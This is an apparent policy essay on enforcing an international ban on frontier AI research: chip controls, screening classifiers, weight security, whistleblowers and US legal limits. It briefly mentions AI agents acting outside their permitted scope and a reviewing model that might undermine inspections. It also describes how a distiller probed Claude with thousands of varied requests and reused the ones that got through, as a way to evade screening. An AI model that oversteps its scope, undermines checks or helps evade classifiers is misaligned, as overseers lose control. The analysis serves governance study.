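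The next measure is to stop such models from spreading, through better company security and restrictions on publishing weights. The closest precedent Scher found for an international control on software was the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to a multilateral export-control list. Efforts to stop models from spreading are weakest against theft by states. AI agents also acted outside their permitted scope in 2026, so guarding a model means limiting what it can do as well as who can copy it.

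A regime could also require AI chips to run only approved models. Scher prefers a list of permitted models to a list of banned ones, because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model can't do forbidden research. To get a model approved, a developer might remove relevant material from its training data, train it to refuse such work, or try to make it "unlearn" what it knows. None of these methods is robust yet. The chips would also have to provide proof of which model they were running, which is difficult when companies keep their hardware and software designs secret. Scher notes that publishers' digital locks on music and films, a similar measure, have a poor record.

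The alternative is to let chips run capable models but screen what people do with them. Automated classifiers would flag forbidden research in the prompts, the outputs and the model's use of tools. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything.

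A poor classifier may not detect a forbidden research project, even one that involves many requests, because the chances of catching each request are not independent. Someone who finds a disguise that works can use it every time. If the chances were independent, a classifier that catches only 1 percent of forbidden requests would miss all 1,000 in a project with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

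According to Anthropic, a developer trying to distill Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Someone trying to disguise forbidden research could do the same. A screen therefore has to detect both the testing and the research that follows, and its operators have to fix each weakness faster than users can find another.

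A more basic limit is that approved-model lists and screening work only on monitored chips. A copied model in a secret data centre would be subject to neither, and it can run on relatively few chips. A regime would have to find almost every relevant cluster in the world to be confident in its screening.

A covert project might still need monitored chips to apply its discoveries on a large scale. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review training code on known clusters and look for unpublished methods. A project that secretly invented a better training method would then risk exposure if it used the method on a monitored cluster. The review doesn't help against a project with enough hidden chips for both research and training.

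Inspectors could also classify what chips are doing from signs such as power use and memory traffic, without reading any text. This could help separate training from inference, but most forbidden experiments would be harder to tell apart from permitted ones. Inspectors would probably also rely on AI to read the code, and they would need to know that users could not trick the reviewing model and that the model was not undermining the checks itself.

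### Models and people as things to guard

Scher writes that automating AI research would make a ban harder for a government to verify in some ways and easier in others. Models are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. But monitoring models intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

| | Researcher | Model |
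|---|---|---|
| Copying | A successor takes years to train | A copy takes as long as a file transfer |
| Concealment | Absence from work and home may attract attention | Weights fit on a portable drive, but running them takes chips |
| Memory | Nobody can make a person forget | Developers can try to remove knowledge, so far unreliably |
| Consent | Can refuse, resign or report the project | Whoever holds the weights can train refusals away |
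| Rights | Has rights to speech, privacy and movement | Has no recognised rights, though its users do |

A closed model is easier to control than human researchers until someone leaks it. Its developer should know where every copy is and can record everything it does, while researchers live in many countries, talk to friends in the same field and go home at night. After a leak, the model is harder to control because its weights can be copied. If a government persuades a scientist to leave a covert project, the project loses that person's skill, but if the government seizes one copy of the weights, the project can carry on with another.

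Inspectors can also examine a model far more thoroughly than they can examine a person. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one word of the question, or retrain a copy to find out what it can do. But the quality of these tests depends on how much access inspectors have, and a covert project will not submit its copy of a model for inspection.

For a regime that hopes to discourage covert work, the most important difference may be that people have to consent to it. A covert project must persuade or coerce each expert it wants to recruit, and anyone who declines then knows the project exists. Using a stolen model doesn't carry that risk. Its developer may have trained it to refuse forbidden research, but whoever has the weights can retrain it. Anthropic also warns that safeguards do not carry over to distilled models.

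A regime therefore has better tools for controlling models than for controlling people when the aim is to prevent a first leak. Once a model has leaked, almost everything the regime can still do to it depends on finding the chips it runs on.

### What American law would allow

Scher bases his claim about legal objections on an earlier paper (Mark and Scher, 2025). *Governing AI R&D* examined how American courts might treat two policies. One would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing powerful models. The other would classify some AI research as secret, even when private researchers produced it.

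The First Amendment protects speech, so it matters whether a court would regard weights or methods as speech. The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence for an encryption program. A district court held that the program was protected speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, because object code instructs a machine rather than communicating with people.

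Mark and Scher argue that weights are like object code, because a model may have trillions of them and engineers don't discuss them one by one. Training algorithms are more like Bernstein's program, since people write them, read them and teach them in university courses. On this view, the government can restrict a model more freely than the ideas behind it. The argument is plausible but untested. The Bernstein decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

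A critic could reply that a language model exists to produce language, so restricting the model restricts what people can say and read with it. Mark and Scher partly agree. They expect courts to protect text that people deliberately produce with a model, and they advise lawmakers to assume that models are highly protected too.

Even then, they think a licensing system could survive. Courts treat a licence to speak as an administrative prior restraint, a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. The government can impose one if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, allows appeals to a court and bears the burden of justifying each refusal. Courts review rules that do not depend on what a model outputs less strictly than rules against particular content. They have already upheld restrictions on software for printing guns and simulating nuclear reactions.

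Rules against particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would have to be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, gives the government some support. The Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. A government might likewise be able to restrict a model because of harm it could do later.

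Classifying research is much harder to defend. To stop someone from publishing, the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to suppress the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A judge did block *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government could point to what such weapons had already done. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for suppressing research because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

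Licensing models therefore seems to meet fewer constitutional objections than classifying research. Mark and Scher say either policy would still need a new law, because the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. They also considered the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the president direct industry, but concluded that it was meant to secure supplies for national defence and would be risky to rely on for restricting models.

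Nine months later, in June 2026, the Commerce Department tried a different approach, issuing an order under existing export law. Harvard Law Review questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under that law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a release normally means handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and Fable's users see only its answers.

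Commerce could reply that distillation makes a model's answers nearly as revealing as the model. But the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Transferring the weights would probably count as a release. Existing law may therefore be better suited to stopping the transfer of a copy than to stopping distillation. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

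Ordinary rule-making would put the government on firmer ground but might take too long. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days but may last 180 for a complex rule, and a final review of up to 90 days. Not counting drafting, a complex rule could therefore take 360 days, about three times the lag between closed and open-weight models. Congress could shorten the process, and there are exceptions for emergencies and military matters.

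Mark and Scher studied free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, which covers fair procedure and equal treatment. They did not study the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, so their work supports licensing models better than it supports screening everyone's use of them. Controls on researchers would affect perhaps tens of thousands of people. Comprehensive screening would examine what everyone writes when they use AI on a monitored chip. Most of these people do no AI research, and some would have good reasons to object.

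## What would controls on people still achieve?

Controls on people can do more than withhold their skills. Some keep untrustworthy insiders away from weights and code. Others make it easier for someone who knows about secret work to report it. If either function survives automation, some controls on people will remain useful even when a model can do everything an expert can.

| Measure | Main function | Effect of automating research |
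|---|---|---|
| Bans on research | Withhold skill | Each expert matters more while some steps still need people, and much less afterwards |
| Limits on travel | Withhold skill | The same |
| Vetting of insiders | Guard access | Grows in importance as the weights become more valuable |
| Interviews | Supply witnesses | Fewer researchers know about a covert project, so technicians and suppliers become better people to ask |
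| Whistleblower channels | Supply witnesses | Fewer insiders could report a project, so each of them matters more |

These measures can interfere with each other. A researcher barred from leaving the country, as some in China now are, cannot easily report a secret project from somewhere safe. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore treats restricting a whistleblower's movement as retaliation, and it voids any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a protected report. Without a similar exception, the non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed could be used to punish a scientist for reporting that the consortium had broken its own rules.

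### While a few steps still need people

Partial automation makes each remaining expert more valuable to a covert project. Suppose people must do a share h of the research and agents do the rest without taking up any human time. One expert can then complete as much research as 1/h experts could before. The table shows what this means for a project that once needed 100 experts, assuming that one in ten of those it approaches agrees to join:

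| Share of work that needs experts | Experts needed | Share of that need one recruit meets | People who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1% | 900 |
| 25% | 25 | 4% | 225 |
| 5% | 5 | 20% | 45 |
| 1% | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | None | 0 |

If a project needs only 5 percent as many human experts as before, each defector contributes as much as twenty would have. Stopping one defector therefore achieves more, but a government also has to stop nearly everyone with the right skills. If 10,000 people have those skills and controls keep 99 percent of them away, 100 are still available. A project that needs 100 experts would have to recruit all of them, but one that needs five could choose among them.

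The number of refusals also falls. Each refusal is dangerous for the project because the person who refused may know what it is doing. Recruiters can reduce this danger by describing the work vaguely, and a government can reassign people who already work for it in secret. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but at any acceptance rate, a project that needs fewer people will have fewer refusals.

An expert's value drops sharply once models can also do the last steps, because even 1,000 chips might run tens of thousands of artificial researchers, and one more human would add little. The drop will probably be less sudden than the table suggests, because models may get better at the last steps gradually or help less experienced people learn them. Until models can do those steps, chips and the number of agents one person can supervise limit how much an expert can achieve.

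It is hard to tell from outside when controls on experts stop being useful. Experts seem to matter less as models take over more tasks, but each expert may be most valuable to a covert project shortly before models can do the last task that still needs a human. A government that relaxed its controls because models could do 95 percent of the work might do so just when the controls mattered most.

Automation can also make research methods more valuable to outsiders for a while. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that using a stolen training recipe takes compute, data and engineering talent. A model that does most engineering supplies much of the talent, so more outsiders could use a secret that an employee let slip, at least until models can easily rediscover such secrets.

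### Researchers who might need very little compute

Controls on people could still matter for rogue academics and others with few resources, even under a regime with excellent control of chips and weights. Scher expects these researchers to make progress slowly, or by finding a new approach to AI, if they make any at all. If the new approach ran on ordinary computers, a government could control little besides the researchers themselves.

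The draft agreement lists several candidates, including connectomics (mapping the connections between brain cells), other brain-inspired methods, fast genetic algorithms, and older AI built on explicit rules. It would not necessarily restrict them from the start, but it would let the regime do so if one seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues observe that today's models need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, though not that a small group would find them soon.

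Researchers who develop new approaches may remain important for longer than others as AI research is automated. Agents do best on problems with a clear score, and a new approach may score worse than established methods for years before it overtakes them. Persisting with it during that time takes the kind of judgement that agents have shown least so far. This is a guess about future models, though, and a model with that judgement would remove the difference.

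But controls on people are also least reliable here. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative approach might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware, whereas intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project. Nobody can list in advance the people who might have the decisive idea, so a government trying to cover them all would have to monitor many neuroscientists and mathematicians whose work will never lead to a powerful AI.

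Some lighter measures could still help. Researchers who oppose a ban on principle may publish their results, so Scher suggests monitoring public research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it collects scientific literature to look for signs of nuclear work. The draft agreement also asks each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. An honest researcher could use it to report a dangerous result, provided that doing so did not lead to punishment.

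### From people who know methods to people who hold keys

Guarding access becomes more important as models improve, because the same theft gives the recipient more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, with a stolen insight, which can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. They conclude that some insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, since they help an outsider build frontier AI instead of just using it. This contrast largely disappears when the stolen model can do research, because the thief can also use it to develop the next one.

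AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that someone with unthrottled access could easily copy even very large files of model weights. At a gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy. If the developer limits all outgoing data to a megabit per second, it takes about three months. Someone who can lift that limit is therefore a much greater risk than a colleague who can only send the model questions.

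A model that can do research would change whom a regime most needs to control. At present, it is mainly researchers who know how to train a frontier model. With such a model, an administrator who has never trained one could do more damage than a senior scientist, so the regime would most need to control people who can copy the weights or authorize someone else to, such as system administrators, security engineers and a few executives.

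The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people can access the weights. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. Halving the individual risk through better vetting would reduce that chance to 39 percent, while limiting access to 50 people would reduce it to 5 percent. The individual risk is invented, and a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on whoever still had access. But the comparison suggests removing access from most staff before investigating their private lives.

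If methods lose their value, a regime could lift many restrictions on most researchers and keep strict ones for a small group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, and expect measures at the top two to reshape how a company works. Programmes to detect staff who might steal or leak appear at the third level, while the highest levels involve government-standard vetting, isolated facilities, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting insights restricts far more of everyone's daily work than protecting model weights does, because insights exist in conversations, documents and people's memories.

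Twenty specialists consulted for the report rated recruiting people and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are opinions about what attackers could do and do not show how often attackers succeed, but they suggest that better cybersecurity alone is unlikely to be enough.

Vetting is of limited use when the threat is the government doing the vetting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that other countries can trust an agreement only if weights are secure even against the country that operates the data centre, and they suggest that countries work together on the security. An American background check might satisfy the US government that an engineer would not help China, but it would not assure the Chinese government that the engineer would refuse to help the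 US break the agreement.

Restricting access also means fewer people can notice wrongdoing inside the sanctioned project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends protected channels for raising concerns, formal ways to dissent, and stronger whistleblower protections within a government-led project. A regime could follow this advice without letting everyone copy the weights. Some staff could have the right to inspect what the model is doing and talk to outside overseers, while others control access to the weights.

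### Who would report a secret project?

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering first among eight measures against covert projects, and most of the eight depend on what people know or can be persuaded to say. The ranking is based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits, because no government has yet tried to enforce such a ban.

A simple calculation shows how automation could weaken this defence. It is only an illustration. If each of n insiders has a chance p of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

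1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, the chance of a report within a year is about 99 percent for a staff of 500, 39 percent for 50 and 10 percent for 10. Over five years, the chance for the staff of 10 rises to about 39 percent. A project that replaced most of its staff with agents could therefore go from almost certain exposure to a good chance of staying secret for several years.

The assumption of independence flatters the large project's chance of exposure. People in a secret project are likely to share a loyalty, because their employer chose them for it, or to fear the same punishment. Suppose that in half of all projects nobody would ever report, while in the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of doing so. The average is still 1 percent, but the results are quite different:

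| Staff | Independent decisions | Shared loyalty in half of projects |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 50% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Shared loyalty barely changes the chance of a report from the smallest project but halves it for the largest. If loyalty works roughly like this, whistleblowers would not have exposed every large project even without automation, so automation removes less protection than the first calculation implies.

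The calculation also leaves out people who aren't on the research staff, such as those who build the data centre, install the chips, supply the power and keep the accounts. Suppose a project has 10 researchers and depends on 200 such people, each with only a 0.2 percent chance of reporting in a year because they know less about its purpose. The chance that at least one person reports is then 39 percent a year, the same as for a project with 50 researchers and nobody else. A project still needs these people after models take over the research, so the regime should make it as easy for an electrician to report as for a scientist. The draft agreement covers contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives who might suffer retaliation.

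The chance of reporting also varies between projects. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of leaks rises with the importance of the development and the number of people who know about it. Scher and colleagues similarly expect some people in a secret project to worry about superintelligence. But the people who join may be those who worry least, and a project can hide its purpose from most of them.

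Secret work inside AI companies could follow the same pattern. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* says such work could involve fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two secret projects at Google that became public in 2018. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. According to the post, by default only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

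### Making reports and interviews work

A regime can try to compensate for fewer insiders by making each of them more likely to come forward. If 50 people each had a 1 percent chance of reporting, 10 people would each need about a 5 percent chance to make a report equally likely. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. He models the rewards on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

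That record suggests money and legal protection bring in reports about companies. Reports about a state's secret AI project are harder to get, because there may be no fine to fund a reward, and the government may treat the informant as a traitor. Scher and colleagues worry that countries would see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Asylum has better precedents, such as a 1949 American law that allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter with their immediate families.

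Even people who report private companies had weak protection. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, AI company staff in the United States had no dedicated protections and had to rely on patchy state laws. Governments can improve on that without waiting for an international agreement.

Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and ready within a year, since neither needs new technology. Both can also address broader questions than technical checks, which often confirm only narrow claims about a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests adding lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He would use a weak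 signal only as a reason to investigate further.

Automation changes who is worth interviewing. A covert project that needs known experts leaves traces in their careers, and the draft agreement would have inspectors monitor where such researchers work. Once a project can manage without these experts, they may all truthfully tell inspectors that they know nothing about it. Scher and colleagues also suggest interviewing technicians who know how to build data centres, as a way to find hidden chips, and those interviews would still be useful.

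Sting operations could also still work after AI research is automated. Inspectors would pose as a covert project and offer to hire researchers or rent chips from their owners. Scher presents this as a way to catch willing participants, but it would also make everyone else suspicious of offers from real covert projects. Stings aimed at chip owners depend less on expertise.

A whistleblower's report is useful only if someone acts on it. Under the draft agreement, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the governing council calls for an inspection. But the council must decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher points to a stronger model in the chemical weapons treaty, which allows short-notice inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, although no country has ever requested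 one.

Ordinary intelligence gathering can help check a report or find a project nobody has reported. Documents and satellite images from member states helped nuclear inspectors investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find, because it needs relatively few data centres and chips, and its other inputs have no notable physical footprint. Agencies could also look for payments for chips or new staff, and could still look for the chip payments if automation replaced the staff.

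### Would people obey a ban?

Criminal law deters people before there is any banned research to detect. Scher expects a ban on frontier research to carry social stigma and possibly prison sentences, and investors to withdraw for fear of prosecution and financial loss. His speculative estimate is that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. At least the direction seems right, since few researchers would risk prison to do work they could not openly publish or sell.

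Even if the estimate is accurate, partial automation could keep research output from falling as far as the number of researchers. If agents let each remaining researcher do the work of twenty, human effort at 1 to 10 percent of its former level could produce 20 to 200 percent of the former output. The shortage of chips would lower that range considerably, especially if investment had fallen too.

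Controls on people should still have some deterrent effect once AI research no longer needs human experts. The threat of prison might deter the person who decides to start a covert project, as well as the people who fund it or rent out chips. The draft agreement would forbid funding, hosting and supervising banned research as well as doing it. Those who fund, host or supervise research may have no research skill themselves, so automation is no reason to drop these parts of a ban.

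A national ban is much weaker against a project run by the government that is supposed to enforce it. Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare that participating in such a project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. A dishonest leader can easily make such a declaration, but it still gives subordinates a reason to refuse and some protection if they report the order.

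### Should a regime keep controls that only withhold skill?

When models can do the research and outsiders can get them, there is a good case for ending restrictions that serve only to withhold skill. Career bans and travel limits would affect perhaps tens of thousands of people, most of whom would never have joined a covert project. By then, the restrictions might deprive such a project of almost nothing. They could also leave the regime with fewer witnesses, because people who have lost their work and freedom of movement have less reason to help the authorities and less chance of reaching safety if they do.

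The risk of abuse strengthens this case. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive and hard to repurpose, while some of the other measures he lists would need extremely careful safeguards. A government that already tracks where scientists work and travel could easily use the same system against its critics.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt, one to ten people might control superintelligence. If they are right, that is a reason to accept some risk of abuse to stop superintelligence, but it doesn't justify a control that contributes little to stopping it.

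A better argument for keeping the restrictions is that even a short delay helps. Suppose a covert project has ten staff, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting it, and would take two years to succeed. The chance that at least one of them reports it in that time is 18 percent. If restrictions on researchers slow the project by six months, the chance rises to 22 percent. With the 200 suppliers from the earlier example, the chance rises from 63 to 71 percent. Other countries also gain six months to respond or to make progress on safety.

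The argument holds only if the controls cause a delay. If a model can replace every expert, a travel ban causes none, however valuable a six-month delay would be. The argument is stronger for controls on sharing unpublished methods and the results of large experiments, because this information can save a project time even when it has plenty of artificial researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years. A rule against disclosing the longer-lasting ones also restricts a researcher much less than a ban on changing jobs or leaving the country.

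Governments will find it hard to tell when a particular restriction no longer causes any delay, and the officials who run the controls have an interest in keeping them. The experiment described earlier, which compares experts and newcomers using the same model, could help with both problems. If newcomers did as well as experts in repeated trials with the best model outsiders could plausibly obtain, restrictions on researchers' careers and travel could lapse automatically unless the government showed that they still served another purpose.

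## How does the answer change with the design and timing of an exclusive regime?

Controls on researchers matter most if the regime begins before research-capable models exist, and least if it begins after anyone can download one. Their importance falls in between if a single project holds and guards the models, or if governments let development continue at an agreed pace and publish the methods.

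| Situation | Value of controls on researchers | Main point of control |
|---|---|---|
| Halt before research-capable models exist | Essential | Researchers and chips together |
| Sanctioned project that guards research-capable models | Essential for its own staff, usually secondary for others | Weights and the people near them |
| Regime begun after such models are public | Nearly useless for withholding skill, secondary for finding covert projects | Chips |
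| Paced development with open research | Nearly useless for keeping methods secret, essential for people who can reach the weights | Declared chips and weights |

### A halt before models can do the research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 aims to stop AI development before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low even by 2025 standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model that year, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

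At a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could not secretly train a large model. But the same cluster could perform 10^21 operations in a little over two days, and half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less computation than that. The limits on chips would therefore stop large training runs but still allow a lot of research into better methods.

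Articles VIII and IX of the draft are meant to deal with this. Article VIII restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that would evade the limits, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would class each restricted activity as "controlled" (legal but monitored) or "banned". Countries could not allow anyone to teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

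Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

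A long halt depends heavily on these articles. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 operations would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After ten years, it would achieve as much as a run almost 60,000 times larger would today. If the ban cut research effort to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve only threefold over those ten years. However, progress might well slow by less than effort falls.

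The draft would also let people keep using existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought models were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That is harder to say in late 2026, when OpenAI's agents complete almost half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Someone doing banned research could have a legal model write most of the code.

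A halt that began now would therefore keep AI research partly automated. At this stage, a covert project needs only a few experts, and each can achieve a great deal. The stage might pass in a few years without a halt, but a halt could prolong it for as long as the agreement lasts, and controls on those experts would remain essential throughout.

Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a regime has to control inference as well as training, and they expect this to require more invasive measures. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit a data centre with slow network cables that let it run models but not train them. Inspectors have no similar way to separate forbidden research questions from permitted ones.

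### A project that guards its models

The clearest proposal for a single international project is Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium, which would have strict rules for staff. Automating the research would remove one reason for those rules, since the project would no longer depend on most of its scientists. But outsiders would still lack the model, and a departing scientist could tell them about the project's unpublished methods.

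The AI Futures Project has made rough guesses about how much progress in algorithms would leak. In one design, researchers work inside a secure boundary but go home, and the public sees only reports that American and Chinese auditors have approved. The project guessed that about 47 percent would leak, mostly in the memories of people walking out. It guessed 14 percent for a stricter design, in which researchers and auditors live on site and cannot leave or send any information out. The project's members say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

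Suppose the sanctioned project makes its methods 100 times more efficient, and these percentages apply on a logarithmic scale. A covert project would become 8.7 times more efficient if the staff went home (100^0.47), but only 1.9 times more efficient if they could not (100^0.14). If efficiency improves threefold a year, the difference equals almost a year and a half of progress, which is a large effect for a control on people when models do all the research.

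Confined staff who cannot send messages cannot report wrongdoing, so everyone outside would have to trust the auditors. Automation might make confinement more practical, since a project could manage with far fewer people. Those people might also understand less of the research, which would leave them less to reveal. Confinement would still be a severe demand, and good researchers might refuse to join.

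The case for controlling researchers outside the project depends on the regime's aim. If the aim is only to keep the sanctioned project ahead, restricting other people's careers is secondary, because a covert team of humans is unlikely to keep up with millions of artificial researchers. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, a covert team that reached it second would still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone. They suggest that a globally monitored project might be acceptable only after other conditions had been met, possibly including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment. On their view, controls on outsiders would matter almost as much as under a halt.

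### A regime that begins after the models are public

The draft's limit of 16 H100s makes sense for preventing large training runs, but it would make much less sense if anyone could download a research-capable model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a model the size of today's top open ones. They could support about 670 artificial researchers by Chan and colleagues' central figures, or about three by the pessimistic estimate based on the human brain. Those researchers would have few chips left for experiments, but the hardware would be legal to own and nobody would be monitoring it.

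A regime in this position would have to lower the limit, probably by a lot, because developers can compress models to run on fewer chips. It would also have to control what people did with models in the declared data centres. Scher and colleagues warn that verification could become more expensive as models improved and "might even become impossible".

Bans on AI research careers would then deprive a covert project of almost nothing, but it would still be worth watching or protecting people who sell chips, build data centres or know the results of large experiments.

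Theft has a narrower effect than publication if one government secretly copies the weights and keeps them to itself. Controls on researchers then no longer withhold skill from that government, but they still withhold it from everyone else. Other countries may not know about the theft. They could reasonably keep the controls for a while, though they should not rely on them against a state with good spies.

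Controls on chips could eventually bring back controls on people, this time on chip engineers rather than AI researchers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and dispersing the engineers so that their joint knowledge was lost. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as its own plan or better. But he or she warned that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of declared chips and might matter a great deal if everyone else had given theirs up.

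Making chips requires factories and know-how built up through practice, so chipmaking skill may remain scarce for longer than skill in machine learning. Scher and colleagues say a regime could monitor semiconductor engineers if countries were willing to pay for it. They suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper, because a few rogue engineers would struggle to build a chip factory.

### Paced development with published methods

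The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends almost the opposite of Hausenloy and colleagues' secrecy. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. *Introducing Plan A* describes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, followed by superintelligence in 2040 if AI systems have proved trustworthy enough by then.

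Nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results would become public at once, but weights and some training data would stay secret. Members of the public could buy time in the research data centres and run experiments there with the same access as company staff.

The plan gives up the secrecy of methods mainly for political reasons. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and it thinks outside experts would find mistakes in companies' safety arguments that a few officials would miss. Openness would also make it harder for a government or company to abuse its power, and companies would have less reason to race for methods they would immediately have to share. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the appeal of openness as a chance to "learn what's scary and stop doing that". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo,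 who co-wrote the plan, contrasted it with AI projects that hoard secrets for competitive reasons.

None of these reasons depends on models replacing researchers, so the plan does little to support the obsolescence argument, but it shows how a regime might work without keeping its methods secret. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects if research were open. The plan would therefore slow the discovery of new methods and get most improvement from additional chips, which do not leak the way methods do.

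Suppose the declared developers increase their effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) 1,000-fold. The table applies the project's guesses, again on a logarithmic scale, to show how much more efficient a covert project would become:

| Source of the 1,000-fold increase | Open research | Staff go home | Staff confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods only | 102 times | 26 times | 2.6 times |
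| 100 times the chips, methods 10 times better | 4.7 times | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |

Open research with slow progress in methods helps a covert project only a little more than closed research with fast progress. If the guesses are roughly right, a regime has much less need to confine scientists, provided it can slow the search for new methods. But limiting which methods people may develop is itself a control on research, even if inspectors enforce it in data centres.

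One critic imagined how such a limit might fail. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training data set that supposedly makes its model more pleasant to use, apparently with the national regulator's approval. Academics suspect that the model has also become more intelligent, although the usual tests don't show it, and complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct what the company did. Regulators in other countries would have to decide whether this was a breach while handling complaints about many other models. Small advances could plausibly get through.

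The plan still needs controls on some people. *Introducing Plan A* says guards would look for storage devices on anyone entering or leaving the data centres. It also predicts that better lie detectors will help rule out covert projects by 2040, which would mean testing people who might know about such projects.

### Objections to open research

Some readers think the plan relies far too much on chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader would limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime, citing American secrecy about military radar and nuclear weapons as precedents. The reader also proposed that American and Chinese officials work inside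 each other's laboratories.

The project replied that such rules would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety arguments. It was open to the rules if they had enough political support and there was a way to reduce that harm. Another reader supported the project's bet on compute, saying that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. But their figure describes past progress in one line of research, so it cannot rule out a new approach that needs little compute.

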